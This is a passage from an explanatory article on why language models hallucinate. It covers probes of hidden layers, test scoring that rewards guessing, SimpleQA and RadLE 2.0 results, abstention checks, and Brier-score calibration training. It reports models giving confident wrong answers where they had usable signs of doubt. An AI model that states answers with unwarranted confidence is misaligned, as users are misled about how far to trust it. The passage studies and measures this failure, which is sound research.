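The probe's advantage shrank as the prompts became less familiar, but most of it remained after any single change. For the one model that got worse under combined changes, the probe had helped very little to begin with. On the changed prompts, the probe was compared only with the model's own confidence, so we can't tell from this comparison whether entropy would have done equally well.

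The researchers also used the probe to correct some answers, by adjusting the hidden numbers towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, though in one model it also made 36% of the originally correct answers wrong. Earlier studies of other tasks had found that errors a probe could detect were hard to correct this way.

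Most users can't use a probe, because it needs access to the hidden layers, which companies don't usually provide for their leading models. Like the audit models described earlier, it also needs labelled examples of the task.

### Why tests reward a guess

A signal of uncertainty inside the network affects the reply only if training connects the two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and even one with a 1% chance earns more than "I don't know", which always earns zero.

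A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess that has a probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p).

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). The break-even point is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

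Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the choice of score can matter. OpenAI's web article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on these questions. The last three rows of the table give points per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages with different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
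| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy alone. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model but got only two more right. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. If each error lost a full point, both models would have scored worse than a program that always replied "I don't know", though neither had been told of any penalty.

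Most of the popular tests use the kind of scoring that favours o4-mini. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has another language model grade each response from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that includes invented details.

A developer who picks models by accuracy will clearly tend to pick ones that guess. It is less clear how much of the guessing in current models comes from this, since the argument isn't based on a comparison of models trained with and without the incentive to guess. Other parts of training could also contribute, such as raters preferring confident answers.

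Developers could instead change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong word. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that this might reduce overall performance, because researchers don't fully understand why predicting the next word works as well as it does. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, pointed out in the same article that a model that declines every question is useless.

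Language models can decline to answer. When OpenAI first tested models on SimpleQA, its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than comparable models that answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that the reasoning models may have used their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know.

### Asking twice and stating the penalty

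Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make a model decline to answer more often. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. They used all the SimpleQA questions and four leading models of late 2025. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a point.

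| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after check | Wrong, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions without being told to. The models must therefore have had usable information about many of their errors but answered without using it. The check also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so anyone who compared the models on accuracy would have thought it made them worse.

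Checking whether a model gives the same answer every time has the same weakness as an ensemble, because the answers also agree when the model repeats a mistake. Between 9% and 20% of the questions still had a wrong answer after the check.

The researchers also tried an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the prompt. Without the consistency check, explaining a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Models can therefore adjust how often they decline when told the scoring rule.

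The models don't adjust enough to the penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. This is direct evidence of overconfidence. The researchers used default settings, and these models have since been replaced, so the effects may differ in size now. The paper also acknowledges that people rarely mention a penalty when they ask a chatbot an ordinary question.

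### Radiology cases with a penalty for confident errors

A 2026 test of medical diagnosis called RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam") penalizes confident wrong answers. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model rated its confidence in every diagnosis from 0 to 4, and it could also reply "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

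The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The maximum works out to 10 points per case, so the radiologists averaged 4.9 points per case and the best model 3.8.

Abstaining at the right moments can greatly raise a model's score under these rules. Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had replied "I don't know" to 60 of the cases it got wrong and 20 of those it got right, it would have earned 1,000 and lost 200, doubling its total to 800 despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

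This helps explain why different models led on different measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 led on the score that included confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand over to a person. Meta had recently cut that model's rate of invented answers nearly in half, because the model declined to answer more often. Grok 4.5 had more knowledge than its predecessor, but it also gave wrong answers more confidently, and its rate of invented answers rose.

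Models designed for medicine did badly, as did openly available ones. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The researchers said that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Specialised training evidently doesn't ensure that a model will recognise the limits of its speciality. A model whose training examples always pair a scan with a diagnosis may have had little chance to learn when to decline.

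The cases are not typical of a radiologist's daily work. The lab described them as complex when it introduced the first version of the test. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 83% for radiologists, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. The results for the second version came out before the full scientific paper the lab had announced.

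The scoring rule may also reward exaggeration. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every confidence level, a model that is 60% sure should claim the highest level. If that level is worth 10 points, the model would gain 2 on average (6 minus 4), compared with 1 at a level worth 5 points. Such a rule would reward a model for telling a 40% chance of being right from a 60% chance, but not for telling 60% from 95%.

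### Training a model to state its confidence

Other scoring rules do reward accurate percentages. One is the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average penalty is 0.30 if it states 100%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it states 70%. The model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

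In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues used this rule to train language models. Each model reasoned about a question, answered it and stated its confidence in the answer. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score. The models became much better calibrated without losing accuracy, both on the kinds of data used in training and on other datasets. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, often made calibration worse.

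This suggests that stated confidence can carry over to new subjects, which is more encouraging than the 2022 finding that predictions of what a model could answer became poorly calibrated on new tasks. However, the new datasets also consisted of questions whose answers a program could check. A model that has learned to state low confidence about obscure people in one quiz can do the same in another, but recognising that it can't do an unfamiliar kind of work is a much bigger step.

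Kalai and colleagues suggest adding stated penalties for wrong answers to the tests developers already use, instead of writing new tests just for invented answers. A developer could then check whether a model trained to abstain declines more often as the penalty grows, and whether the answers it does give are correct often enough to meet the confidence threshold for each penalty. If most of those tests cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, good results would still leave the model's behaviour on other tasks uncertain.

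### Missing facts and unfamiliar tasks

Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, a language model can decline to answer, and a user can repeat a question and compare the answers. Declining was the default in the model that Anthropic studied.

But a familiarity signal, like a classifier's confidence, can fail when the familiar part of an input hides the part that should raise doubt. A classifier can stay confident about an unfamiliar picture that activates familiar features. Similarly, a famous researcher's name activates a language model's features for a familiar person, even when the question is about a paper that the model can't identify.

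Some researchers doubt that these internal signals reflect truth at all. A 2025 paper by Cheang and co-workers, cited by Ravulapalli and colleagues, argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling knowledge from its training. Such a signal could be used to detect when the model has nothing to recall, as with an unknown birthday. It would be much less useful when the model recalls a common misconception, or when the task doesn't depend on recall.

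Counting letters is a task of the second kind. When told to say how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The correct answer is 1. The model had all the information it needed, since the whole word was in the prompt. The task is hard partly because language models receive text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts correctly, so the older model mainly lacked a good method.

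The probe experiments tested a task that didn't require recall. New words had little effect on the probe, but a new rule for using those words largely removed the signal it relied on. In one variation, a later instruction replaced the action for a noun, so the right answer was the new action. In another, an action applied only within a marked part of the prompt. When models got these wrong, a probe recovered the right action barely more often than a random choice from the list would. The score for detecting errors depends on the probe's answer, so it can't work well in these cases.

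The models that described X-rays they had never been given had a different problem, because part of their input was missing. Recognizing the topic as familiar could make this worse, since a question about a chest X-ray is ordinary for a model trained on medical text.

Asking a model the same question twice can catch some of these failures, but only when its answers vary. If a model answered the question about "DEEPSEEK" with 2 half the time and 3 the other half, two attempts would disagree half the time. If its faulty method always gave 2, the attempts would agree and the check would miss the error.
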